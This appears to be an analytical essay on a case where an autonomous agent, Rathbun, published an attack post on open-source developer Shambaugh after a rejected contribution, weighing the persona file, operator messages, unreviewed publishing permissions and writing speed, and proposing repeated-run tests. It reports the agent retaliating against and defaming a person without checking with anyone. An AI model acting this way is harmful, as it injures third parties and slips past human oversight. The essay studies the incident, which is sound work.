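| Trigger | Scheduled checks of GitHub, which the agent managed itself on the operator's instructions | Whether the operator sent a message just before the attack |
| Permissions | The agent had its own accounts and a blog where it could publish without review | How closely the operator was watching |
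| Number of attempts | No other known attacks by this agent | How many rejections this agent and similar ones accepted quietly |
| Changed prompt | One later message telling the agent to act more professionally | Repeated runs with the same model and a different persona file |

The persona file is harder to interpret than its most quoted lines suggest. OpenClaw's default file already encouraged agents to have opinions, to be resourceful before asking for help and to revise the file as they learned who they were. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests that a person wrote that line. But the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" appeared, and the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents. The combative tone might therefore have come partly from the developer, the operator, the agent itself or other agents'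 posts.

The file also included the rule "Don't be an asshole" and the advice "Charm over cruelty". Quoting only the combative lines makes the file sound more like an order to attack than it was.

The operator's account of the trigger, quoted in The Shamblog, is also incomplete. The operator says typical messages to the agent were "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". These messages contain no instruction to attack, but they did discourage the agent from checking with anyone first. The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not".

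Shambaugh's best evidence that the agent acted alone is its speed. The contribution, the attack and a later apology all came within one 59-hour stretch of activity, and he thinks the agent researched and wrote its posts too quickly for a person to have done it. This speed is good evidence that software wrote the text, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because an operator can type a one-line order in seconds.

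He also considers whether a human was posing as an AI. Part of his evidence is an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. That estimate appears to be a misreading of Li's figure for accounts with irregular timing, so it shouldn't affect the odds much.

The agent's permissions are clearer. The operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh from what the agent could publish. As with the manifestos, requiring the operator to approve each post would have helped only if the operator didn't want the attack.

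Without repeated runs, nobody can say how much the persona file mattered. A subheading in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* states that the file "drove the agent's aggression". That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of runs with and without the file. After the operator asked for more professional behavior, the agent apologized and attacked nobody else, but it might have done so anyway after the public criticism.

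If the operator's account is true, the record shows that Rathbun did more than follow orders but did not do everything by itself. It does not show who made the persona combative or how often such an agent would retaliate.

Shambaugh argues that even an order from the operator wouldn't clear the agent, because ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for it through their websites. A commenter called ag replied that the operator would have asked for "an emotional response arguing against discrimination", not a hit piece. Researchers could test both ideas by giving an agent the same rejection many times, with the published persona file, a neutral one, and each of those two orders. They would have to repeat this with several models, because the public record doesn't identify the model that wrote the attack, and the operator switched between providers so that no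 company could see everything the agent was doing.
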